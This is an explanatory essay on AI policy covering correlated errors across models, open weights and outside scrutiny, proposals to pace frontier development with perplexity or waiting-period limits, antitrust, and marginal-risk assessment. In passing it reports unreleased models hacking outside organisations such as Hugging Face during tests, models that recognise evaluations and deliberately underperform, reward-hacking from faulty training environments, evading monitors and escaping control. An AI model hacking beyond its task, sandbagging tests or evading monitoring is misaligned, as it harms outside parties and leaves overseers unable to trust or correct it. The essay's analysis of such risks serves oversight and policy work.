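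Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that people overstate the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) object that the usual models assume separate decision-makers make independent errors, which is implausible for both people and algorithms. They also show that one system can combine several algorithms' judgements. In their hiring simulations, a shared system that averaged all the firms' estimates did best, followed closely by firms deciding separately, with an ordinary shared algorithm some way behind. They aren't sure such a combination is practical, because somebody would still have to build each of the component algorithms.

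They also argue that a single algorithm makes problems easier to find and correct. This applies to closed AI models, where one update can reach every user, but not to open-weight models that people have already copied.

Their reassurance about exclusion carries over less well. When the number of jobs is fixed, each person the shared algorithm wrongly rejects leaves a job for someone else, so total unemployment stays the same. But if a shared model leaves the same security hole in 500 companies' software, no other company benefits in return.

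How independent are today's models in practice? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people and measured how often the models made errors on the same items. The average correlation was 0.39, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that they always coincide. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, for k models with average correlation r:

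k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Nine models together are worth about 2.2 independent votes. Going from five models to nine adds only 0.2, and adding more similar models would never bring the total above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Some of those items may be ones on which a reasonable reader could disagree with the majority.

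Mathematics gives a cleaner test, since the answers are less open to interpretation. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%, so checking models two at a time can badly underestimate the chance that they all fail. An error in the answer key would also look like a shared failure, and even a few errors would matter among only 17 problems, but the models are still much less varied than the number of companies suggests.

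Stronger models seem to be more alike. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. In one unusual case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though neither company had publicly described any link between the models.

Common sources partly explain why different AI systems fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made decision systems more likely to fail the same individuals. Results for systems built on the same base model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it.

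Distillation makes the problem worse. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, found that models distilled from a common teacher shared more weaknesses than the models they started from. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reviews earlier research and reports that a student model can also inherit and amplify its teacher's lack of variety.

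This is awkward for people who want to spread AI widely, because fine-tuning and distillation are the cheapest ways to do it. The hundreds of thousands of modified models on Hugging Face come increasingly from five families, so they add far less diversity than you would expect from their number. Zuckerberg wants legal protection for distillation, but that would make it harder to achieve his other goal of having several frontier developers whose models have different values.

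Diversity can also reduce accuracy. In Kohli's tests, the best single model matched or beat the majority vote of all nine, except on one dataset where it trailed by 0.2 points, which was within the margin of error. Few organisations will voluntarily choose a weaker model for the sake of variety, because they would make more mistakes themselves even if the whole system became more robust.

This argument depends less on the pace of progress than the other arguments for many developers. Models built from the same sources will share flaws whether progress is fast or slow, although slower progress gives people more time to notice them.

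### Outside scrutiny

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks safety comes from correcting errors in the open, as in medicine and aviation. He wants more researchers outside the big companies to be able to study the most advanced systems. Open weights help because they let researchers examine a model's internal computations as well as its answers. When a model processes a sentence, it produces intermediate numbers called activations. Anyone who runs the model can record these, but an ordinary API returns only the final output.

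*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) used this access to test whether reading a model's activations gives a more independent check than having another model review its work. Developers often use such reviews, but they fail if both models make the same mistake. Activations might help because two models could reach the same wrong answer by different internal routes.

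Researchers at Columbia University and the bank Capital One took 15 open-weight models from five families and gave pairs of them the same true and false claims. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations to predict whether a claim is true. In their written answers, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3% of the time. The rate fell to 9.1% when the researchers used the probes' predictions instead.

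The improvement came entirely from the probes being more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, so looking inside the models did not make the two checks more independent. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between the probes' errors but barely changed how often both accepted a false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

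Their formula shows why this matters. If two checkers wrongly accept a fraction p and q of false claims, and their errors have correlation r, the fraction that both accept is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

If one checker misses 10% of false claims and another misses 5%, and their errors are independent, both would miss 0.5% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for written answers, both would miss 2.1%. The most they could both miss is 5%, when the weaker checker catches none of the false claims that the better one misses.

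Outsiders could have done part of this work on closed models. The researchers also asked each model about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error, even without an answer key to check against. This test needs only the models' answers, while the comparison with activations needs access that closed developers don't normally give the public.

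A closed developer could give selected researchers the same access, but it would decide who qualifies. Konwinski complains about an Anthropic policy that could silently degrade a model's responses when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Under such a policy, a researcher using an API can't be sure the model is responding normally, whereas a downloaded model changes only if the researcher changes it.

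Open weights are only a partial solution. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, so a dangerous behaviour that appears only in the most capable systems will show up first in models that outsiders can't inspect. Last year's model is still a fairly good guide to this year's if progress is gradual, but if progress is very fast, findings may be out of date before anyone can use them. Large models are also expensive to run, which is why Konwinski wants a shared research centre with frontier-scale computing power, funded by public and philanthropic money. He accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest companies.

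This argument also supports open weights more than it supports having many developers. A few good open-weight models, even from one or two companies, would give researchers most of what they need. Gorbett and colleagues needed several model families because they were comparing them, but many other experiments need only one.

### Resilience

Some people would rather protect what attackers might target than limit who has the technology. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that this generally works better, using the example of phishing, in which criminals send fake emails to steal passwords. When someone asks a model for a polite business email, the request often contains no sign of fraud. An email provider can see the sender, the links and thousands of similar messages, and can block phishing emails whichever model wrote them.

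Howard made similar proposals in 2023. Governments would regulate risky uses of AI rather than the training of models, hold the people who cause harm responsible, and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. If criminals could use a laboratory's DNA printer to make a pathogen, Howard would secure the printers, which he considers a much smaller job than restricting the world's computers. He also argues that AI must find a weakness before it can help anyone attack it, so it should also be able to identify that weakness for defenders.

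A major advantage of this approach is that it still works after other safeguards fail. Restricting access to a model is much less useful once a developer publishes a comparable one or a thief copies one, but a secure printer remains just as secure. This approach also protects against people who don't use AI.

However, wider access raises the standard these defences have to meet. Suppose 100 people have the desire and the means to carry out a certain attack, and each has a 1% chance of success. On average, one will succeed. If wider access to AI raises the number of such people to 10,000, defenders have to reduce each person's chance of success to 0.01% to keep the average at one.

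They may manage this in cybersecurity, where the same model can find a flaw and help to fix it. Meta's essay cites Hugging Face, which used widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident. Platformer's columnist draws the opposite lesson from that summer's events, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations during routine tests, and argues that developers that can't reliably contain their own models shouldn't rush to give them to everyone. Both have a point. Open models helped the defender, but the attack on Hugging Face came from a closed model that OpenAI had not released, so neither open nor closed weights would have solved the problem.

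Defenders' success depends heavily on how long they have before attackers get the same tools. OpenAI and Anthropic have given some of their strongest models to selected cyber defenders first. Zuckerberg proposes that companies share unfinished versions of new models with the government so that it can secure critical systems, and he acknowledges that the government might have a temporary advantage in using them. This is sensible, but it means even his plan relies on some people having the technology before others.

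Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through society over decades, which would leave plenty of time to strengthen defences. A company can update its email filter in a day, but a hospital or a water utility may take years to replace old equipment. If dangerous AI abilities arrive before the equipment is replaced, it will still be vulnerable even though defences exist.

Biology is the hardest case, and supporters of wide access treat it differently from cyber threats. Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) reports that the July op-ed favoured broad access to counter cyber threats, but coordination between governments and other institutions to counter biological ones. In the August essay, Zuckerberg notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money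 in it. He would change his approach if harmful examples began to appear.

Platformer objects that Zuckerberg never explains what to do about harms that nobody can correct afterwards, such as an engineered pandemic. This is a serious gap, because the first case could be catastrophic. He also wants regulators to approve new treatments faster, but a vaccine would still have to go through trials, manufacture and distribution while the disease spreads. His proposal to control the production and distribution of dangerous materials looks more promising, because governments can start on it now without having to guess how quickly the models will improve.

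## The case for several developers under shared rules

Some people accept both sides' main fears, that one reckless developer could endanger everybody and that one dominant developer could too. They want several frontier developers to keep competing under a minimum safety standard that binds all of them. Asawa and Gonzalez argue that unsafe AI and consolidated power are not the only options.

In the earlier example of nineteen careful developers and one careless one, a minimum standard that made the careless company as safe as the others would cut the total risk from 11.7% to 2%. All twenty would remain in business to check each other's power. But the standard would work only if it applied to the careless company and someone could identify which company that was.

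### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks competition can raise safety standards somewhat even without rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how each company builds its models, and is not fixed like the odds in a roll of the dice. He believes one careful company can make the others more careful, and calls this the "race to the top".

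Safety practices spread between companies partly because rivals can adopt any safety technique that a company publishes. Detailed public analyses of risk also help outsiders oversee the whole industry. Recruitment puts further pressure on rivals. Amodei asks new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

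A company can do more to raise its rivals' standards if it is ahead of them, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The race to the top is plausible for practices that recruits and customers notice and that take few resources, such as publishing a risk report, but most of the evidence for it is Amodei's own experience. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The race to the top is also poorly suited to slowing development, which is the main reason to want binding rules as well. A company that copies a rival's slowdown loses ground to every company that doesn't, and its customers get a weaker model.

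### What the proposals would require

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei called for the United States to regulate frontier models somewhat as it regulates aircraft. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mostly required disclosure, because it was hard to know in advance which safety rules would matter. Amodei says the company had seen in its own safety framework that a fixed list of requirements can lead a developer to put 95% of its compliance effort into things that matter very little and miss some of the biggest risks.

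By June Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for stricter rules. A qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could accelerate the other dangers. A government agency could run them, or the government could authorise and inspect private testers. The government could block a model's release only if the model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these four areas. Amodei would also add protections against political favouritism.

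Testing a model before release comes too late to prevent some accidents, such as when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) gives that incident as one of two reasons to slow development itself. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does more and more of the work of building the next AI.

He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

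1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that outsiders can verify its commitments. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify what the other does.

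None of this would halt training. Amodei thinks that spending an extra year or two on making models behave as intended, before they reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the most novel. A developer that trained a model more capable than any before it would have to wait before using that model in research on even stronger ones. Parekh (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks.

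A waiting period limits how many times a year AI can help build its own successor. If every generation needs the previous one's help, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year and a 90-day wait allows at most four. The rule would have little effect while each generation takes many months to develop, but would restrict development much more as it sped up.

The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per generation absurdly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that self-improving AI needs six more generations to reach the level he worries about. Six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei hopes for. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because a company can use its older models to prepare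 the next training run while it waits. Häggström wants development to stop, and he compares Amodei's plan to slowing down slightly while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

OpenAI has also asked for shared rules. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt common standards for frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). According to Outlook Business, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for common standards and for closer cooperation between governments and AI companies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had made his own proposal in July.

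On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. But they want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved.

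The proposals differ on who decides, who enforces and what triggers a slowdown:

| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who checks and enforces them | What triggers a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Government | Authorised testers; the government can block a release | A test finds unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
| Amodei, September | Companies first, then companies and governments together | Embedded evaluators check; governments would have to add penalties | Companies and governments would agree limits on the rate of progress |
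| Amodei's speed limit, November | Legislators | Embedded evaluators could check; the law would bind | A developer finishes a model that advances the frontier |
| OpenAI, November | Developers, with society deciding how far AI should exceed people | Unspecified | A model reaches an agreed capability limit before safeguards are ready |

OpenAI's plan is the least developed. Constantin notes that it doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or the penalty for breaking the rules. In principle, it is still stricter than Amodei's speed limit, because a capability limit with a safety condition stays in place until somebody meets the condition, which could take years. A waiting period ends after a fixed number of days, whether or not anyone has learned to control the model.

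### Measuring capability

A capability limit needs a measure that every developer can use. OpenAI favours perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To measure how well it has learned, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens,

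loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

Pretraining loss is this average for a model that has completed only the first stage of training. If a model gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its loss is 1.39 and its perplexity is 4. On average, it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

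Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. He concludes that perplexity should show how fast that intelligence is growing, even if nobody knows which abilities will appear next. He published OpenAI's figures, although they help competitors see where the company stands.

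Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central part of the plan in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity (the loss) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects models to get better at recognising tests, and today's main auditing methods to work less well. Developers would therefore commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first limit until they could monitor AI well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

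This limit might take effect soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for the evaluation organisation METR. OpenAI had tested 13 models on unseen material from its own codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, had a loss of about 0.876. Going from there to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate but about 14 months at the new one.

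The acceleration may not be quite that large. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits to using little test data.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki and published Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the exchange of data and considers loss an excellent research tool, but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

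Loss misses what a model learns after pretraining. Much of its skill at tasks such as solving scientific problems and writing code comes from the second stage, reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared loss with an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
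|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The first four models are OpenAI's and the others are Anthropic's. The companies measured loss on different data, so we can't compare their losses. Among OpenAI's models, a loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A low loss is good evidence that a model has at least a certain level of ability. But a safety limit relies on a high loss to show that the finished model is weak, and a high loss doesn't show that.

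OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. As Mowshowitz points out, OpenAI's pretraining results barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time its models learned to reason through hard problems, and a limit on loss would have registered almost none of that progress. Loss has fallen quickly since then, so it probably reflects progress better now than it did in 2024 and 2025, though that could change again.

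Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looks worse without making the model any weaker, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing.

His remaining concern is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries more risk of producing unintended behaviour. A model that is rewarded for cheating in badly designed training environments may learn to cheat. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, relays that Anthropic uses thousands of these environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

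A shared limit on average loss per token is also hard to apply across companies, because their models split text into tokens differently. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which makes each token easier to predict. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. The one that splits the passage into 1,250 tokens has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while the one that splits it into 1,500 has an average of 0.67, so only the second crosses a limit of 0.70.

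Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve this problem. Developers would still need to test their models on the same text. They would also need to keep that text out of their training data, because otherwise a model could score well by memorising it.

Most of these objections apply to a limit based on loss alone, and Pachocki explicitly allowed for other measurements. Kaplan would keep tracking loss and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is accelerating AI research. Embedded evaluators would verify the results for models that other outsiders can't use. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly plans to track how much of model development AI does and whether monitoring improves.

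Kaplan's set of measures is better than any single number, but a finished model that recognises a test might deliberately do badly on it, and Pachocki expects this awareness to increase. A model fresh from pretraining has had less opportunity to learn such behaviour. Evaluators should therefore investigate when a developer's pretraining loss falls sharply but its finished models' scores hardly change.

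Compute is an even less reliable measure than loss. Faisal reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, which is the threshold in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Better algorithms let developers get more ability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold catches fewer of the dangerous models each year. Amodei's June proposal has this problem because it uses a compute threshold to decide which models need testing. Legislators could lower the threshold, but then more small developers would have to comply.

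### Companies writing their own rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

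This objection is strong against voluntary oversight but weaker against Amodei's November plan, which asks for a law. But companies that help write a law can shape it to suit themselves. One test is whether a company already does what it wants the law to require. Anthropic's wait of 14 days is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days it recommends for everyone. The gap could mean that Anthropic would wait longer if its rivals had to, or that it wants credit for a rule it doesn't expect to become law. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, which suggests investors didn't expect the voluntary measures to be very expensive, though one day's share price is weak evidence.

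A related worry is that rules protect the companies that already lead. If compliance costs $20 million a year, it adds 0.2% to the budget of a developer that spends $10 billion and 10% to the budget of one that spends $200 million. Testing requirements have this effect unless they exempt small developers or the government pays for the tests.

Limits on progress tend to help developers who are behind, because they can catch up with the leader if everyone has to stop at the same capability. Anthropic's waiting period also applies only to a model that advances the frontier, so it doesn't restrict a company whose best model is in second place. A leader that supports such a rule gives up some of its advantage, whatever its motives. Smaller companies have more reason to worry about who pays for the tests and whether a rival's former staff end up running them.

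### Antitrust

An agreement between competitors to slow down and delay better products could violate American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers before the US Supreme Court, arguing that competing on price would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected this argument because antitrust law doesn't let an industry decide for itself that competition is bad for the public.

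*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". It proposes instead to set conditions for safety talks between companies until there is real leadership in Washington. The suspicion is reasonable, since a broad exemption could cover agreements about prices, customers or wages. A narrow one could let companies share test results and safety methods but still forbid them to discuss commercial plans.

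Pachocki's approach may reduce the legal risk because, as Kaplan describes it, each developer could adopt the limits individually. Companies that separately follow a published standard are legally safer than companies that agree on a release schedule, but the difference shrinks if each company makes its commitment conditional on the others'. Legislation would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. In the meantime, developers have agreed under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to establish common standards.

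Sharing information also has a drawback unrelated to the law. OpenAI's loss figures help outsiders see how fast AI is advancing, but they also show rivals how far they are behind OpenAI. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge can make teams take more risks.

### Developers outside the rules

A rule that binds only American companies would not cover the makers of most leading open-weight models. It could still apply to an American firm that builds on a Chinese model, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5, if legislators wrote it to include modified models. But it couldn't prevent the original release. Amodei says a government should be able to block or reverse the release of a dangerous model, but reversal works only for closed models.

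Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips with each other, withhold them from adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. Other countries could join by meeting its standards, and membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew. This might work on countries that need the coalition's chips, but it gives China a reason to build its own supply. Chinese developers can also use distillation and published research to make up for some of the chips they lack. Parekh notes that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei about China and open source all year.

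Democracies' lead limits how much time they can gain by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that this lead would last about six months if the United States stopped completely. The lead would last longer under pacing, which only slows progress. If American developers moved at half speed and a Chinese rival six months behind them did not slow down, the rival would catch up after about a year, and the American developers would have gained only six months of extra time.

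Amodei wants a year or two, and he also thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. To achieve both goals, the United States has to increase its lead, probably through tighter chip controls, or persuade China to slow down as well. He proposes trying both approaches at once, although chip controls may make China less willing to cooperate. The White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a useful start but provides no way to verify that either country has slowed down.

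## How one developer's risk depends on what others have released

A developer can test what its own model does, but the danger added by releasing it also depends on what people can already do with other developers' models, so nobody can fully assess a model on its own. Comparing it only with models already released is also risky, because every release can look harmless while the total danger keeps growing.

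### Marginal and absolute risk

*Absolute risk* is the total chance of some harm, such as a major AI-assisted cyberattack in the next year. *Marginal risk* is the amount by which a model raises that chance above a *baseline*, which is whatever situation the assessor chooses for comparison. If R is the risk when people have access to a given set of models and tools, the marginal risk of a new model is

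R(baseline + new model) − R(baseline)

Developers often prefer marginal risk because it is easier to estimate than absolute risk. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that the absolute probability of a catastrophe is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. Developers can more easily compare how well people do at a dangerous task with and without a model.

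The result depends heavily on the baseline. In this invented example, a new model takes the yearly risk of a major attack to 2.5%:

| Baseline | Yearly risk at the baseline | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| No modern AI | 1.0% | 1.5 points |
| Models available in 2023 | 1.2% | 1.3 points |
| The situation when the developer released its previous model | 2.0% | 0.5 points |
| Everything rivals offer today | 2.4% | 0.1 points |

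The developer could truthfully say that its model adds only 0.1 percentage points to the risk, while a critic could truthfully say that AI has more than doubled it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the critic's comparison with a world without AI "pre-AI" and the developer's comparison with a world that already has other AI models "post-AI". It finds that developers do not consistently state which baseline they use.

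### How assessors use marginal risk

In February 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open-weight model, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for assessing how much such models add to the risk from closed models and older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on AI openness, summarises the method in six steps. For phone scams in which criminals imitate a relative's voice, an assessor would:

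1. Specify the threat, including who would use the model and against whom.
2. Find out how common the scam already is without open-weight models, since criminals can use closed voice tools or do the impressions themselves.
3. Check the existing defences, such as banks that delay unusual payments.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models let criminals make more calls or fool more people.
5. Judge how hard it would be to defend against the increase.
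6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues surveyed research on seven kinds of misuse and found that most studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. They thought this helped explain why researchers disagreed so much, because studies had covered different steps and made different assumptions. The survey showed that the evidence was thin, not that open-weight models were safe, and Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models and defences improved. Their method covered only deliberate misuse, and marginal risk works differently for accidents.

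Large developers now make similar comparisons in their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published frameworks in October 2025, and at least six of them took rivals' models into account. Microsoft, for example, considers how much a model adds to the tools people already have, including open-weight models. Some frameworks also let a company relax its protections when a rival's are weaker.

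The idea of marginal risk has a longer history in transport than in AI. A European principle requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This works well when a new train replaces an old one. But a new AI model is usually added to the existing ones, so the total risk can rise even if the new model is no more dangerous than any of them.

Tse and colleagues use another baseline in their framework for open-weight models, the same model kept closed. They leave out loss of control, meaning AI that escapes human direction, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release. That is reasonable for deciding whether to publish weights, and a companion framework covers loss of control for frontier models in general. But a danger that is equally large whether the model is open or closed counts as zero marginal risk on this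 baseline, so an assessor who used only this baseline would miss it.

### How small increases add up

Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 1% and each new release raises it by a tenth of its current level. Under a rule that no release may raise the current risk by more than 10%, every one of them passes:

| Releases so far | Yearly risk | Added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 0.10 points |
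| 5 | 1.61% | 0.15 points |
| 10 | 2.59% | 0.24 points |
| 20 | 6.73% | 0.61 points |

Each of the first ten releases adds less than a quarter of a percentage point, but together they raise the risk to 2.6%. The rule fails because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines may create a "boiling frog" effect, in which total risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

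A developer can also get a large increase in risk past the rule by splitting it across several models. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a company can move at the same pace and shrink its marginal risk by taking smaller steps. A single model that raised the risk by 21% would break the 10% rule, but two successive models that each raised it by 10% would pass and leave the risk at the same level.

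The risk drifts upward faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each raise it by 1% a month, it grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year. The post mentions limiting how fast a developer may raise the risk, but adds that nobody seems to have proposed such a limit.

Defences improve too, so the drift isn't inevitable. In the ten-release example, defenders could hold the risk at 1% by cutting it by about 9% between one release and the next. They would have to do this twice as often if releases came twice as fast. Marginal assessments of individual releases wouldn't show whether defenders were keeping up.

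### When equal models appear together

Suppose two companies release equally capable models on the same day, and the yearly risk rises from 1% to 3%. Criminals need only one of the models, so the risk would have risen to 3% even if only one company had released its model. Each company can correctly report that its own model adds no risk given the other's release, so neither assessment accounts for the two-point increase.

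According to Williams and colleagues, a model met the "critical" threshold in Meta's first safety framework, from February 2025, only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. Two equally dangerous models from different companies could both stay below such a threshold, because each would make the scenario possible without the other. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

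The companies don't have to release at the same moment. If each thinks there is a 90% chance that its rival will soon release an equal model, each expects its own release to add only 0.2 points, a tenth of the two-point increase. Both may then release their models, fulfilling each other's predictions. Similarly, in Tan's model of a race, a player who is sure that its rival will deploy is no longer deterred by the size of a catastrophe.

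One way to divide the increase is to average each model's contribution over all the orders in which the models could have been released. Economists call this average the Shapley value. With two equal models, each comes first in half the orders, where it adds two points, and second in the other half, where it adds nothing. Each is responsible for one point, so the shares add up to the total increase. This is useful for accounting, but it doesn't help a third company decide whether to release another equal model, since the risk will be 3% either way.

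An existing model reduces the marginal risk of an equally capable one only when one can substitute for the other, which isn't the case with accidents. The LessWrong post compares AI companies to laboratories that do dangerous experiments on viruses. If a careless laboratory has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its yearly risk is 11.4%. A second, equally careless laboratory raises the total to 21.4%. Because the second adds almost as much risk as the first, a correct marginal assessment would not excuse it.

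Williams and colleagues reason similarly about AI. If chatbots sometimes give dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people who use them. If one poorly controlled model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, two such models could double the chance of an escape, and they might make matters worse by exchanging code or strategies. The increase would be smaller if the models shared the same flaws.

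An extra developer also adds less risk when the existing ones are very dangerous. In an example from a reply to the LessWrong post, each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first such AI has a 90% chance of being unsafe. The risk of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.3% with three. The third developer adds less than three percentage points, but only because the first two have already made a disaster likely.

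### When blocking a release achieves nothing

Defenders of the marginal-risk approach reply that if thousands of people have already downloaded a model that helps criminals, stopping a second company from releasing an equally capable one prevents almost no crime and deprives everyone else of its benefits. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that fixed standards could put developers at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. This argument is sound, although the Forum has an interest in it as an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

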